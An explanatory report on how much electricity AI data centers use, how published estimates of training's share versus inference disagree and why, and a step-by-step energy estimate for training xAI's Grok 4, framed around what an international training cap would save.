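# How much AI electricity goes to training frontier models, and how much a training cap would save

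## What AI uses electricity for

AI data centers are buildings full of specialized chips that companies use to create AI models and run them for customers. They used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body whose statistics underlie much of the work on this subject. Part of the computing goes to frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time, which a handful of companies make. Some proposals for governing AI would impose a training cap on those companies, meaning an internationally agreed limit on the size, number, timing or total computing of the training runs that produce frontier models. The cap is meant for safety, but it would also reduce demand for electricity, and the size of that reduction matters to companies that sell power to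 data centers and to those who plan grids around them.

### From first experiment to daily use

Before a company trains a new frontier model at full size, its researchers train many small models as experiments. Each tests one choice, such as a change in the network's structure or a different mixture of text, and the researchers repeat whatever works at a larger scale. The chips do the same kind of arithmetic as in the full-size run, but in many separate jobs that start and stop at irregular hours. Companies discard most of the resulting models, as well as some large ones that turn out badly. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, that companies use many times as much computing for experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as for final training runs.

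Meanwhile, other chips prepare the training data. Text from the internet is uneven in quality and short on some things a good model needs, so the company uses its older models to filter and rewrite that text and to produce more, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems or programs with tests attached. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, whoever the output is for, and serving means inference for customers and users. Preparing data this way is therefore inference but not serving, and a figure for "inference" may or may not include it.

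Pretraining comes next, and for most models so far it has been the largest single job in the sequence. The chips pass an enormous amount of text through the model in batches. At each token (a word or a piece of one), the model outputs probabilities for what comes next. The chips compare these with the token that actually follows, work backward to find how much each of the model's internal numbers contributed to the error, and adjust every number slightly. The backward calculation takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward one. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Ostrovsky estimates that recent frontier training takes around 10^26 FLOP, on hundreds of thousands of chips. Because those chips work on one model, they have to exchange results at every step, so the whole cluster alternates between calculating and communicating. This is one reason the electrical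 load of an AI data center can jump or fall by more than half of its rated capacity within a second, a pattern the IEA describes for AI facilities generally. Averaged over a day, though, pretraining is a very even load because it runs around the clock for weeks or months.

A pretrained model continues text well but follows instructions badly, so the company trains it further in a stage called post-training. The model first trains on examples of good answers. In the next step, reinforcement learning, it produces many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the chips adjust the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the chip time in reinforcement learning goes into producing the attempts, so this step too is largely inference, even though it is counted as training. Pretraining and post-training together make up the final training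 run. Development compute covers the final run plus experiments, data generation, and failed or unreleased models. Company accounts usually list it as R&D compute.

Serving begins when the company releases the model. A user sends a prompt, and the chips process it all at once, then generate the answer token by token, fetching the model's internal numbers from memory each time. The load rises and falls with use, peaking in working hours. A chatbot response takes about 100 trillion operations, on Ostrovsky's figures, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP equals roughly a trillion responses. Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* describes 10 billion queries a day as four times what ChatGPT reports, which implies 2.5 billion a day. At that rate, serving would take 400 days to match the training run's computation. Heavier uses shorten that considerably. A typical ChatGPT query takes about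 0.3 watt-hours, while an agent that plans and reasons through a task can use around 50 watt-hours in its chips alone, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026).

Most of the chips can do any of these jobs. A company can train on a cluster in March and use it to serve customers in June, with little effect on the cluster's electricity use over the year.

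### Power, energy and facility overhead

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. A final training run that draws 100 megawatts for 90 days, or 2,160 hours, uses 216,000 megawatt-hours. That is 216 gigawatt-hours, or 0.216 terawatt-hours, the unit used for whole countries. A run at 200 megawatts for 45 days would use the same energy but need a grid connection twice as large. Energy therefore matters more to a utility selling electricity, and power matters more to an engineer sizing substations. One gigawatt drawn continuously for a year amounts to 8.76 terawatt-hours.

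The measured electricity use also depends on whether the reading covers the whole site or only the computers. A data center also needs electricity for cooling, lighting and losses in its power equipment. Facility overhead, which the industry calls power usage effectiveness (PUE), is the site's total power divided by the computers' power. It is about 1.1 to 1.2 at large new facilities and often 1.5 or more at older ones. If the 100 megawatts in the example covers only the computers and the overhead is 1.2, the site draws 120 megawatts and the run uses 259 gigawatt-hours.

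Even when overhead is low, much of the electricity goes to equipment other than the AI chips, because the "computers" in the ratio also include ordinary processors, memory, fans and network equipment. Ostrovsky puts the AI chips at less than half of an AI data center's consumption, and Ritchie gives 50% to 60% for the very large facilities of the big cloud companies. Multiplying the number of chips by the rated power of each therefore gives a figure for the data center's consumption that is far too low, perhaps by half.

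People also often confuse electricity with energy of all kinds. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took about 0.31 terawatt-hours. Ostrovsky compares this with the energy a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That is 78 megawatt-hours per person, which is plausible only if it includes gasoline, heating fuel and all other energy. The average American accounts for about 12 megawatt-hours of electricity a year, including use by industry and offices, so the same amount of electricity would supply a town of about 25,000 people. Both comparisons are fair, but only the one based on electricity is useful for thinking about power stations.

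### World and US totals

Data centers used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to IEA figures reported by Our World in Data. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, and about as much electricity as Germany generates in a year. The total includes AI, email, video streaming, online banking and other internet services, but excludes cryptocurrency mining.

Data centers use 1.5% of the electricity the world generates, or 1.7% of what it consumes. Our World in Data uses generation, about 31,800 terawatt-hours, as the total. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts consumption in 2025 at 28,600 terawatt-hours, which is lower mainly because power plants use some of their own output and grids lose some on the way. The share is modest but rising quickly. Demand from data centers grew by 17% in 2025, against 3% for electricity as a whole, according to the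 IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*.

Data centers use about 5% of electricity in the United States. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares the main estimates of that use: 176 terawatt-hours in 2023 from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 183 in 2024 from the IEA, and 177 to 192 in 2024 from EPRI, a research institute of the power industry. The agreement between the Berkeley and IEA figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because the IEA extended Berkeley's method to the rest of the world. EPRI's estimate is a better check because it is based on different evidence, existing and announced construction projects.

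AI-focused data centers, those with large numbers of servers built around AI chips, used about 155 of the 485 terawatt-hours that all data centers used, or about a third. That is half a percent of the world's electricity and an average draw of nearly 18 gigawatts. Our World in Data puts their share of US electricity use at probably around 2%.

### The projection for 2030

Three numbers for 2030 are in circulation, all of them from the IEA, and writers often quote them without the edition.

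| IEA edition | Published | World data centers in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| *Energy and AI* | April 2025 | about 945 TWh |
| *Key Questions on Energy and AI* | April 2026 | about 950 TWh |
| *World Energy Outlook 2026*, Stated Policies Scenario | November 2026 | about 1,000 TWh |

The oldest figure, 945 terawatt-hours, appeared in news reports such as The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The step from 945 to 950 is too small to mean anything, and Our World in Data still prints 945 in a chart drawn from the 2026 report. The current projection is 1,000 terawatt-hours, which *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) attributes to the *World Energy Outlook 2026*. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) places it in the Stated Policies Scenario, which follows policies that governments have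 adopted or announced. The two earlier figures come from a base case in the IEA's special reports on AI, so some of the increase may reflect a different scenario and not a changed view of data centers.

AI accounts for most of the growth in every version. In the April 2026 edition, AI-focused facilities triple from 155 to 465 terawatt-hours, about two thirds of the total increase. For the November edition, *Data centers and AI* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports 120 gigawatts of new data-center capacity by 2030, more than three quarters of it for AI servers. If AI also takes three quarters of the additional energy, its facilities reach about 540 terawatt-hours. A sensible working range for AI-focused data centers in 2030 is therefore 465 to 540 terawatt-hours.

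Capacity is a poor measure of consumption. Running nonstop, 120 gigawatts of equipment would use over 1,050 terawatt-hours a year, but the projected increase is only about 515 terawatt-hours because some of the new data center halls will open late in the decade and many will run below their limit.

The IEA's projected tripling in five years means growth of about 25% a year, half the rate of 2025. Ostrovsky extends the recent trend to 100 gigawatts for AI data centers in the United States alone by the end of the decade. At full load, they would use 876 terawatt-hours a year, not far below the IEA's figure for all data centers worldwide. The IEA expects growth to slow because memory chips, gas turbines and grid connections are scarce, and factories and power lines take years to build. Those limits also explain why its high and low scenarios for 2030 stay within about 100 terawatt-hours of the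 base case, as Ritchie points out. The IEA projection is the better baseline because Ostrovsky's extrapolation leaves out these shortages. But the IEA's figure has risen with each edition, so if it is wrong, I expect it to be too low.

For electricity use by US data centers in 2030, Mytton quotes forecasts of 426 terawatt-hours from the IEA's 2025 report and 383 to 793 terawatt-hours from EPRI. The upper end of EPRI's range depends on how many announced projects developers complete. In the IEA's April 2026 projections, data centers account for only about 9% of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030, but as much as half of the growth in the United States.

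### Why AI's part is an estimate

No meter separates AI's electricity use from that of other computing. The IEA estimates it by multiplying server shipments by the power each type of server draws, with assumptions about how hard the machines work and how much overhead the buildings add. An error in any of these inputs carries through to the total. The split between AI-focused and other facilities classifies whole buildings, which can contain both kinds of computing. An ordinary data center may run AI models on some of its servers, while an AI facility also runs storage and databases. Published data for individual countries are even more limited and do not allow a separate estimate for AI, according to a note to Our World in Data's *Share of total electricity demand coming from data centers* (2026).

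Estimates of the total electricity used by all data centers also differ. S&P Global estimates 788 terawatt-hours for 2025, about 60% more than the IEA. Cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes, probably explains 150 to 200 terawatt-hours of the gap. The rest seems to come from S&P's method, which starts from the installed capacity of data centers and assumes how much of it is in use. The same training figure is therefore a much smaller share of S&P's total than of the IEA's.

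The largest gap in the evidence is what AI chips are used for. Ritchie calculates that 10 billion text queries a day, at a generous 1 watt-hour each, would use 3.65 terawatt-hours a year, about 2% of what AI-focused data centers used in 2025. The other 98% went to some mixture of development, video generation, agents, search summaries, advertising systems and business software. Companies do not publish the breakdown, so it would be a mistake to assume that the remainder is all training or all serving. The missing breakdown is one reason published estimates of training's share differ widely.

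A training cap would affect only part of this electricity use. How much it would save depends on how large that part is and on what companies would do with the chips it freed up.

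## Published estimates of the training share, and why they disagree

Published estimates of training's share of AI computing range from a tenth to two thirds. The low figures are older and come from companies that sell equipment for inference. Amazon's cloud-computing business gave one in a press release, *Amazon Web Services Announces 13 New Machine Learning Services* (2018), and the chipmaker Nvidia gave a similar one in remarks reported in AIwire's *AWS Upgrades its GPU-Backed AI Inference Platform* (2019). The high figures are recent and come from advisory firms, including the consultancies Deloitte and McKinsey (*The future of AI workloads*) and the property-services company JLL (*2026 Global Data Centre Outlook*).

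Two technology companies, Google and Facebook (now Meta), have published figures for their own computers. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) measured energy use at Google in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. Wu and colleagues (2022) published a breakdown of power capacity at Facebook, and EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) repeats their breakdown. EPRI's earlier report, *Powering Intelligence* (2024), gives its own split, drawn from older literature.

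| Source | Period described | What it counts | Whose computers | Training, with experiments | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 2018 | Spending | Cloud customers | 10% | 90% |
| Nvidia, in AIwire | 2019 | Cost | Machine learning "at scale" | 10–20% | 80–90% |
| Patterson and colleagues | 2019–2021 | Energy | Google | 40% | 60% |
| Wu and colleagues | Published 2022 | Power capacity | Facebook | 30% (10% experiments) | 70% |
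| EPRI | Published 2024 | Energy | AI in general | 40% (10% development) | 60% |
| Deloitte | 2023 | "Compute" | World | 67% | 33% |
| Deloitte | 2025 | "Compute" | World | 50% | 50% |
| Deloitte | 2026 | "Compute" | World | 33% | 67% |
| JLL | 2025 | Workloads | World | Larger | Smaller |
| JLL | 2027 | Workloads | World | Possibly smaller | Possibly larger |
| McKinsey | 2025 | Gigawatts of demand | World | 53% | 47% |
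| McKinsey | 2030 | Gigawatts of demand | World | 40% | 60% |

The IEA and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory provide little information about the training share because they count server shipments, which show which servers a company bought but not which jobs it ran on them. The construction projects behind EPRI's 2026 scenarios provide even less. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution briefing, describes the AI servers in the IEA's model as running "predominantly inference" but gives no percentage. In May 2024, EPRI published a split of 10% for development, 30% for training and 60% for use, but in August 2025 it called the division between training and inference unclear.

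### Where "80 to 90% inference" comes from

The most repeated of these figures began as a sales argument. In November 2018 AWS launched Elastic Inference, which let customers rent part of a graphics chip instead of a whole one. According to its press release, customers spent nine dollars on inference for every dollar on training, and the new service could cut the cost of inference by up to 75%. The following March, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said inference made up 80 to 90% of the cost of machine learning at scale. That same week, AWS announced servers built around the T4, an Nvidia chip optimized for inference.

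When those servers went on general sale in September, AWS (2019) attributed the number to its customers and softened it to "up to 90%" of operating costs. AWS repeated the attribution and the "up to" that December in *Amazon EC2 Update*, the post that launched servers with Amazon's own inference chips. A product page for the same servers gives the figure as a share of infrastructure spending. None of these announcements describes a survey or sample.

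Researchers then changed what the percentages measured. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, cited Huang's remark as an estimate that inference is 80 to 90% of the machine-learning "workload", and the December post as a claim that it is 90% of "demand" in the cloud. They dropped the words "up to" and offered both figures as evidence that most companies spend more energy on serving a model than on training it. *Great Power, Great Responsibility* (2022), a paper on reducing the energy that language models use, cites the same two sources for the claim that inference accounts for 80% or more of AI's "computational demand". By April 2026, the Brookings briefing put inference at 80 to 90% of the computing power used for AI. In less than eight years, a remark about cloud bills had become a claim about AI computing in general, without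 anyone adding data to support it.

Cloud bills are a poor guide to electricity use. A customer who rents a chip to answer requests pays for it even when no requests arrive. AWS designed Elastic Inference to address this problem, and the software company Autodesk expected it to save 75% by ending payments for idle chips. If all inference spending in 2018 contained as much waste, the nine dollars spent on inference would shrink to $2.25 of useful chip time, and inference would take 69% of the total instead of 90%. The true correction is probably smaller, because 75% was the vendor's best case and idle chips still draw some power.

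The customers also did very different work from a frontier developer. AWS says their uses include object detection, speech recognition, personalization and fraud detection. A fraud detector takes little compute to train compared with a large language model, and it then runs on every card payment. A ratio of nine to one is quite believable for that kind of business, but it is not evidence about a company that trains a new frontier model every few months.

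### Google's and Facebook's own fleets

Of these estimates, only Google's is based on measured energy. For one week of April in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, Patterson and colleagues added up the electricity used by all of Google's graphics chips and TPUs (AI chips that Google designed), including their dedicated servers and network equipment and the facility overhead. They could distinguish training jobs from inference jobs on those chips.

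Some inference also ran on ordinary processors. The researchers measured the processor time used by inference software libraries with Google's internal profiling system, which tracks time by library. They converted that time into energy using power sensors in the servers. Machine learning accounted for 10% to 15% of Google's energy use in each of the three weeks. EPRI puts inference at 60% of that machine learning energy and training at 40%.

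The main known errors make inference's share look too large. Other software uses some of the same libraries, and the method may count some processors twice. Training's true share was therefore probably a little above 40%. A bigger worry is that the estimate covers only three weeks in April and could easily miss a large training run at another time of year.

"Training" in this study covers research, development and testing as well as the models that Google released, and final training runs accounted for a tiny part of the total. Google used 15.4 terawatt-hours in 2020. If the April shares held all year, machine learning took 1.5 to 2.3 terawatt-hours of that, including 0.6 to 0.9 for training. Training GLaM, a Google language model with seven times as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3, took about 0.004% of Google's annual consumption, or roughly 0.6 gigawatt-hours. That is at most a thousandth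 of the training total. Final runs have since grown (the estimate for Grok 4 is about 500 times as high), so the ratio is out of date, but it shows that "training" can take 40% of machine learning's electricity while the largest runs use a negligible share.

Wu and colleagues instead divided up Facebook's power capacity, with 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Capacity includes idle machines, and a service with daily peaks needs enough for its busiest hour. Much of Facebook's inference came from the ranking and recommendation programs that ran whenever one of nearly 3 billion users opened a news feed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Ignoring inference when calculating resource consumption*. Little of it had to do with chatbots. EPRI adds that the breakdown may predate the company's work on very large language models.

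The data on both fleets predate ChatGPT. Because AI's share of Google's energy use had held steady for three years, Patterson and colleagues predicted that the carbon footprint of training would level off and then shrink if the whole field adopted efficient practices. AI-focused facilities now use about a third of all data-center electricity. The Google study is still the best example of how to measure the split between training and inference, but its percentages should not be applied to 2026.

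### What the forecasts rest on

Deloitte's series is the easiest to quote but has the weakest basis. Its footnote cites the World Economic Forum's *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), an article by Rodrigo Liang, chief executive of SambaNova, which markets its AI chips as energy-efficient. Liang estimates that training used about twice as much electricity as inference in 2023, but he names no source. For 2025, he refers to an "emerging consensus" that the two would be roughly equal. He expects inference to lead in 2026 but gives no figure, so the two-thirds share in Deloitte's series seems to be Deloitte's own estimate.

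Liang's article also most likely confuses power with daily energy. It gives the consumption of a rack of Nvidia chips as 120 kilowatt-hours a day. Deloitte mentions an inference rack that needs 370 kilowatts, almost three times as much as the same supplier's training rack, which would therefore need about 125 kilowatts. Running all day, that training rack would use 3,000 kilowatt-hours, 25 times Liang's figure. The two-to-one ratio could still be right, but Deloitte's series adds no independent evidence for it.

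In McKinsey's published model of data-center demand, training accounts for 23.1 gigawatts in 2025, inference for 20.9 and other computing for 38.3. By 2030, training is projected to reach 62.2 gigawatts and inference 93.3. Training therefore falls from 53% of AI demand to 40%, even though it nearly triples, growing by 22% a year. Its share of all data-center demand, AI and conventional together, stays at 28%. For a power company, "the shift to inference" means that both loads grow, with inference growing faster.

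Forecasts of when inference will overtake training differ less than their headlines suggest. McKinsey writes that it will happen by 2030, but its model's growth rates, 35% a year for inference and 22% for training, imply 2026. JLL expects that inference could overtake training in 2027, and Deloitte puts the two at the same level in 2025. All three dates fall within two years, but firms that read each other's reports tend to converge, so the agreement deserves only modest weight.

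The estimates disagree about how much AI computing there is. JLL attributes about a quarter of data-center workloads in 2025 to AI, while the IEA's figures imply a third of data-center electricity and McKinsey's imply more than half of data-center demand. EPRI assumed 10 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide for 2025, while McKinsey's figure is 44. McKinsey's training capacity alone would use 202 terawatt-hours a year if it ran nonstop, but the IEA's estimate for all AI-focused data centers is 155. McKinsey must be counting capacity that is often partly idle, AI work in ordinary facilities, or both. Its gigawatts are therefore not a reliable basis for calculating terawatt-hours, though its ratio of training to inference may still be usable.

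EPRI also cites a 2024 analysis by Ege Erdil that gives a theoretical reason to expect shares near one half, at least at companies that both train and serve large models. Spending on training and spending on running models can partly replace each other, because a company can improve its answers by training a better model or by letting the existing one compute for longer on each question. If it spent nine times as much on one as on the other, moving a little money to the smaller budget would improve its answers a lot. EPRI notes that this argument counts against a drastic shift in the near term but does not prove an even split.

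Growth also raises training's share of electricity use, because today's training runs are for the next generation of models, which are usually much larger than the ones customers use now. If the growth of training runs slows while usage keeps rising, inference will use more electricity than training.

### Five questions to ask about any figure

1. Is the figure measured or forecast? A date in the past is no guarantee of a measurement. McKinsey's and Deloitte's shares for 2025 are as much the product of assumptions as their shares for later years. A measurement comes with a description of which machines the researchers covered, for how long, and with what instruments. Of the figures above, only Google's has one.

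2. Does it count money, chips, power or energy? At Google, machine learning performed 70% to 80% of the arithmetic operations but used only 10% to 15% of the energy, so the choice of unit can change a share by a factor of five. Even power and energy can give different answers. Suppose a company reserves 50 megawatts for training and 50 for serving. If the training chips average 80% of their limit and the serving chips 50%, training has half of the capacity but uses 62% of the energy.

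3. Does "training" mean final runs or all development? Ostrovsky reports that final runs made up less than a quarter of spending on R&D compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. If half of a company's computing goes to development, its final runs may therefore take less than an eighth. The largest single run, at about 100 megawatts in early 2025 by EPRI's estimate, was only 1% of the AI capacity that EPRI assumed for the world. The boundary with inference matters too, since much of post-training is itself inference. Deloitte repeats an Nvidia estimate that post-training in aggregate uses 30 times as much computing as the original training. If that is even roughly right, moving post-training from one column to the other would overturn any published split.

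4. Whose fleet is it? A bank that runs a model somebody else made does almost no training. A frontier developer does a great deal: in OpenAI's reported budget for 2024, training was ahead of inference. Cloud companies fall somewhere in between, because they rent chips to both and often develop models as well. A world figure is an average over all of them, weighted by the size of their fleets, and it may describe none of them well.

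5. Are recommender systems included? These are the models that choose posts, products and advertisements, and they run constantly on the largest platforms. Imagine a company with 100 megawatts of AI capacity, of which 30 go to development and 70 to inference. If recommender systems account for 10 of the 30 and 50 of the 70, the remaining AI work splits evenly, 20 to 20. The company can thus truthfully report a development share of 30% or of 50%. A cap on frontier training would leave recommender systems alone, so the second number is the more relevant one.

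### Reconciling "90% inference" with "training leads"

The Brookings briefing puts inference at 80% to 90% of AI computing in 2026, and McKinsey puts it at 47% in 2025. Using the top of the Brookings range, training's share is 10%, which is 43 points below the 53% implied by McKinsey's figure.

Neither figure is a measurement, and they describe different periods. The 90% figure dates from 2018 and 2019, before language models dominated AI computing. It is also a share of spending, while McKinsey's is a share of power. Excluding idle chips, at the idle rate Autodesk reported, raises training's share from 10% to 31%, which closes about half the gap. That is the most generous correction, so the real one closes less.

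Differences between the fleets explain some of the remaining disagreement. AWS was describing its customers, while McKinsey's total includes the frontier developers. Suppose those developers use two thirds of their computing for development, which is about what OpenAI's reported spending implies if research counts as development, and everyone else still uses 31% for training. If frontier developers run 30% of the world's AI capacity, the average training share is 42%. To reach McKinsey's 53%, they would have to run 60% of it. That is a lot for a handful of companies unless it includes everything Google and Meta own, and those fleets also run enormous recommender systems, which lower the development share.

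About 11 of the original 43 points therefore remain unexplained in the 30% case. McKinsey may classify recommender systems as conventional computing, which would raise training's share of AI, or it may count the inference done during development as training. Its estimate for training may also be too high. The published figures are not detailed enough to tell which explanation is correct.

The 80 to 90% claim is not useful for estimating the effect of a training cap, because it was not about frontier developers or electricity. A more defensible range for training's share of AI computing in 2025 is 40% to 53%, with Google's old measurement at one end and McKinsey's model at the other. Applying that range to the 155 terawatt-hours that AI-focused data centers used that year gives 62 to 82 terawatt-hours for training. This total covers all companies' training of all kinds of models, including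 speech recognizers and advertising models, while a cap would limit only frontier runs.

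## Calculating the electricity used by one training run

Outsiders can estimate the electricity used by a single training run from the number of operations in it. They first work out how long the chips needed for that arithmetic, then multiply the time by the power that the chips and their building drew:

> energy = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilization) × power per chip including its server × facility overhead

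Dividing the number of operations by the speed each chip actually reaches gives the chip-seconds, and dividing by 3,600 converts these to chip-hours. Multiplying the chip-hours by the power used per chip gives the electricity used.

### What goes into each term

The number of operations is the hardest term to find. If the developer has published the model's size and the amount of training text in tokens, Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, calculates the number of operations by multiplying the parameters (the model's internal numbers) by the tokens and then by six. Each parameter takes about two operations per token in the forward calculation and four in the backward one. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active ones count. For Llama 3.1-405B, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, Epoch AI estimates 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP),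 which corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Many developers keep those details secret. Researchers then estimate the total from the chips a company is known to have used, or from the model's scores on standard tests. For models with known totals, estimates from test scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even an estimate that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, and a "speculative" one by a factor of about 30.

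A compute estimate based on chip time already assumes a utilization. Using a different utilization in the formula is an easy mistake to make and hard to notice, and it produces a different chip time from the one the estimator started with.

An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format that developers have used for most recent models. Actual training is slower because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and for results from one another. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50% of the peak speed according to Epoch AI, and 30% to 40% according to EPRI.

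The H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, but the server around it also uses power. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip, 1.82 times the chip's own rating. Network equipment in a large cluster adds more. For Grok 4, Epoch AI multiplies the chip's rating by 2.03 to get peak power, then by 0.75 because clusters draw on average about three quarters of their peak during training. The result is 1,066 watts per chip.

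The Grok 4 estimate uses a facility overhead of 1.2. The general formula in Epoch AI's database uses 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's unusually efficient buildings, so this choice alone can change the answer by 11%. With both overheads included, each chip adds 1,705 watts to the site's peak, and the chip's own 700 watts is 41% of that. This agrees with Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a collection of its findings, where the chips account for about 40% of the power in AI data centers.

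### Grok 4, step by step

Epoch AI listed Grok 4 in mid-2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. With H100 chips and 40% utilization, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Each chip performs 989 trillion × 0.4, or 396 trillion, useful operations per second.
2. 5 × 10^26 operations at that speed take 1.26 trillion chip-seconds, or 351 million chip-hours.
3. At 1,066 watts per chip, the computers use 374 gigawatt-hours.
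4. With a facility overhead of 1.2, the site uses 449 gigawatt-hours, or about 450.

Epoch AI published a figure of 310 gigawatt-hours. The power terms are the same as those used here, so the whole gap comes from the chip time. Epoch AI estimated 246 million chip-hours, compared with 351 million here. It took what was known about the resources behind Grok 3, the previous model, and assumed how far xAI had scaled them up, rather than starting from the number of operations.

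The chips would have needed 57% utilization, which is above the usual range, to perform 5 × 10^26 operations in 246 million chip-hours. The operation count may be too high, because at 40% utilization that much chip time yields only 3.5 × 10^26. Or xAI may have done part of the work in an 8-bit format, in which the chips run faster. But the chip time also looks low. According to EPRI, xAI trained Grok 3 on at least 100,000 H100s, possibly for around 120 days. If the whole cluster was training Grok 3 throughout, that would be 288 million chip-hours, more than Epoch AI's figure for the larger model that followed.

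The true figure is therefore probably above 310 gigawatt-hours, and 310 to 450 is a reasonable range. The estimates of both operations and chip-hours depend on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI warns are often vague.

### Utilization, chips and reinforcement learning

The table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the calculation alone.

| Grok 4 calculation | Electricity |
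|---|---|
| H100 chips, 16-bit format, 40% utilization | 450 GWh |
| Utilization of 30% | 600 GWh |
| Utilization of 50% | 360 GWh |
| Nvidia B200 chips instead of H100s | 280 GWh |
| 8-bit format at twice the speed | 225 GWh |
| 10% of operations in reinforcement learning, at 10% utilization | 585 GWh |
| 20% of operations in reinforcement learning, at 10% utilization | 720 GWh |

The formula holds power per chip constant, so energy is inversely proportional to utilization. Constant power is a roughly correct assumption for ordinary training, because a chip waiting for data still draws much of its power. EPRI expects changes in utilization to have only a minor effect on a server's consumption.

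The B200, the generation after the H100, draws 1,000 watts instead of 700 but is 2.27 times as fast, so it does about 60% more arithmetic with the same electricity. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers can matter even more, at best doubling the speed. DeepSeek and Nvidia have already trained models at least partly in 8-bit, and the format could be standard by around 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025). But Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a speedup of only 1.5 times for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At that ratio, the Grok 4 run would take about 295 gigawatt-hours.

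Reinforcement learning is the least certain part of the calculation. Much of it is inference, during which the chips do little arithmetic each time they fetch the model's parameters from memory. Processing many attempts together lets each fetch serve all of them, but the batch shrinks as the shorter attempts finish, as Yang, Li and Wen (2026) explain in *CTRL*. In the simplest systems, the chips that adjust the model cannot start until the last attempt finishes. Adding chips does little to shorten that wait, according to *Part II* (2025), a paper on the ROLL Flash training system.

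Estimates of the resulting utilization are poor. The main text of Denain and Wu gives 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% for pretraining on the same chips, but their appendix gives 1% to 10% for reinforcement learning. If a tenth of Grok 4's operations ran at 3% utilization instead of 10%, the total would be about 1,000 gigawatt-hours instead of 585. The real increase would probably be smaller, because chips draw less power than usual when they do so little arithmetic, but nobody has published measurements from a frontier run that would settle it.

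Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much computing for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3. That ratio doesn't tell us what share of Grok 4's total computing went to reinforcement learning. If it was a fifth of the operations and ran at 10% utilization, while the rest ran at 40%, it took half of the chip time.

Engineers are trying to reduce this waste. ROLL Flash lets some chips keep generating attempts while others train the model on the finished ones. Yang and colleagues run both jobs on the same chip at once, which made training 1.10 to 1.26 times as fast as switching between them and would cut chip time by 9% to 21%. They tested the method on only a handful of chips, and a cluster of 100,000 has additional delays.

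### Peak power, average power and the yearly share

The run's peak power depends on how many chips xAI had available for Grok 4. The number is not clear, because the company trained the model while doubling its cluster from 100,000 to 200,000. The formula gives these figures for the two sizes:

| Cluster | Length of run | Peak power | Average during the run | Average over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
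| 100,000 H100s | 146 days | 171 MW | 128 MW | 51 MW |
| 200,000 H100s | 73 days | 341 MW | 256 MW | 51 MW |

xAI's site had a peak capacity of about 150 megawatts with the first 100,000 chips and 300 with all 200,000, so the power terms in the formula are probably about 14% too high. That would bring the estimate down from 450 to 395 gigawatt-hours, still within the range above.

With the larger cluster, the yearly average is less than a sixth of the peak, so multiplying a run's peak power by the 8,760 hours in a year overstates its energy more than sixfold. Treating the 51-megawatt average as the load on the local grid would understate that load. The chips are too expensive to leave idle once a run ends, so EPRI expects the site's load to stay fairly steady all year.

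Grok 4's final training run used 0.06% to 0.09% of the 485 terawatt-hours that the world's data centers consumed in 2025, and 0.2% to 0.3% of the 155 terawatt-hours used by AI-focused facilities. These percentages exclude the rest of the model's development.

### How fast runs are growing

Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and reportedly lasted 90 to 100 days on a cluster with a peak power draw of 22 megawatts. At three quarters of peak power, the run would have used about 38 gigawatt-hours. Training Grok 4 took 24 times as many operations but only 8 to 12 times as much electricity, mainly because it ran on newer chips.

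EPRI's 2025 forecast, which Epoch AI prepared, estimates the same factors separately. The computing used in the largest runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018, while AI chips have become 26% to 40% more efficient each year. Training runs for notable models have also become 26% longer each year, so companies need fewer chips at once. With rounded figures, power per run grows by a factor of about 2.3 a year (4 ÷ 1.4 ÷ 1.26).

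Longer runs reduce the power needed but not the energy used. The energy used per run has therefore been growing by 4 ÷ 1.4, or nearly threefold a year. A forecast of power alone understates the growth in a run's electricity use, by a factor of more than three over five years when run length grows 26% a year.

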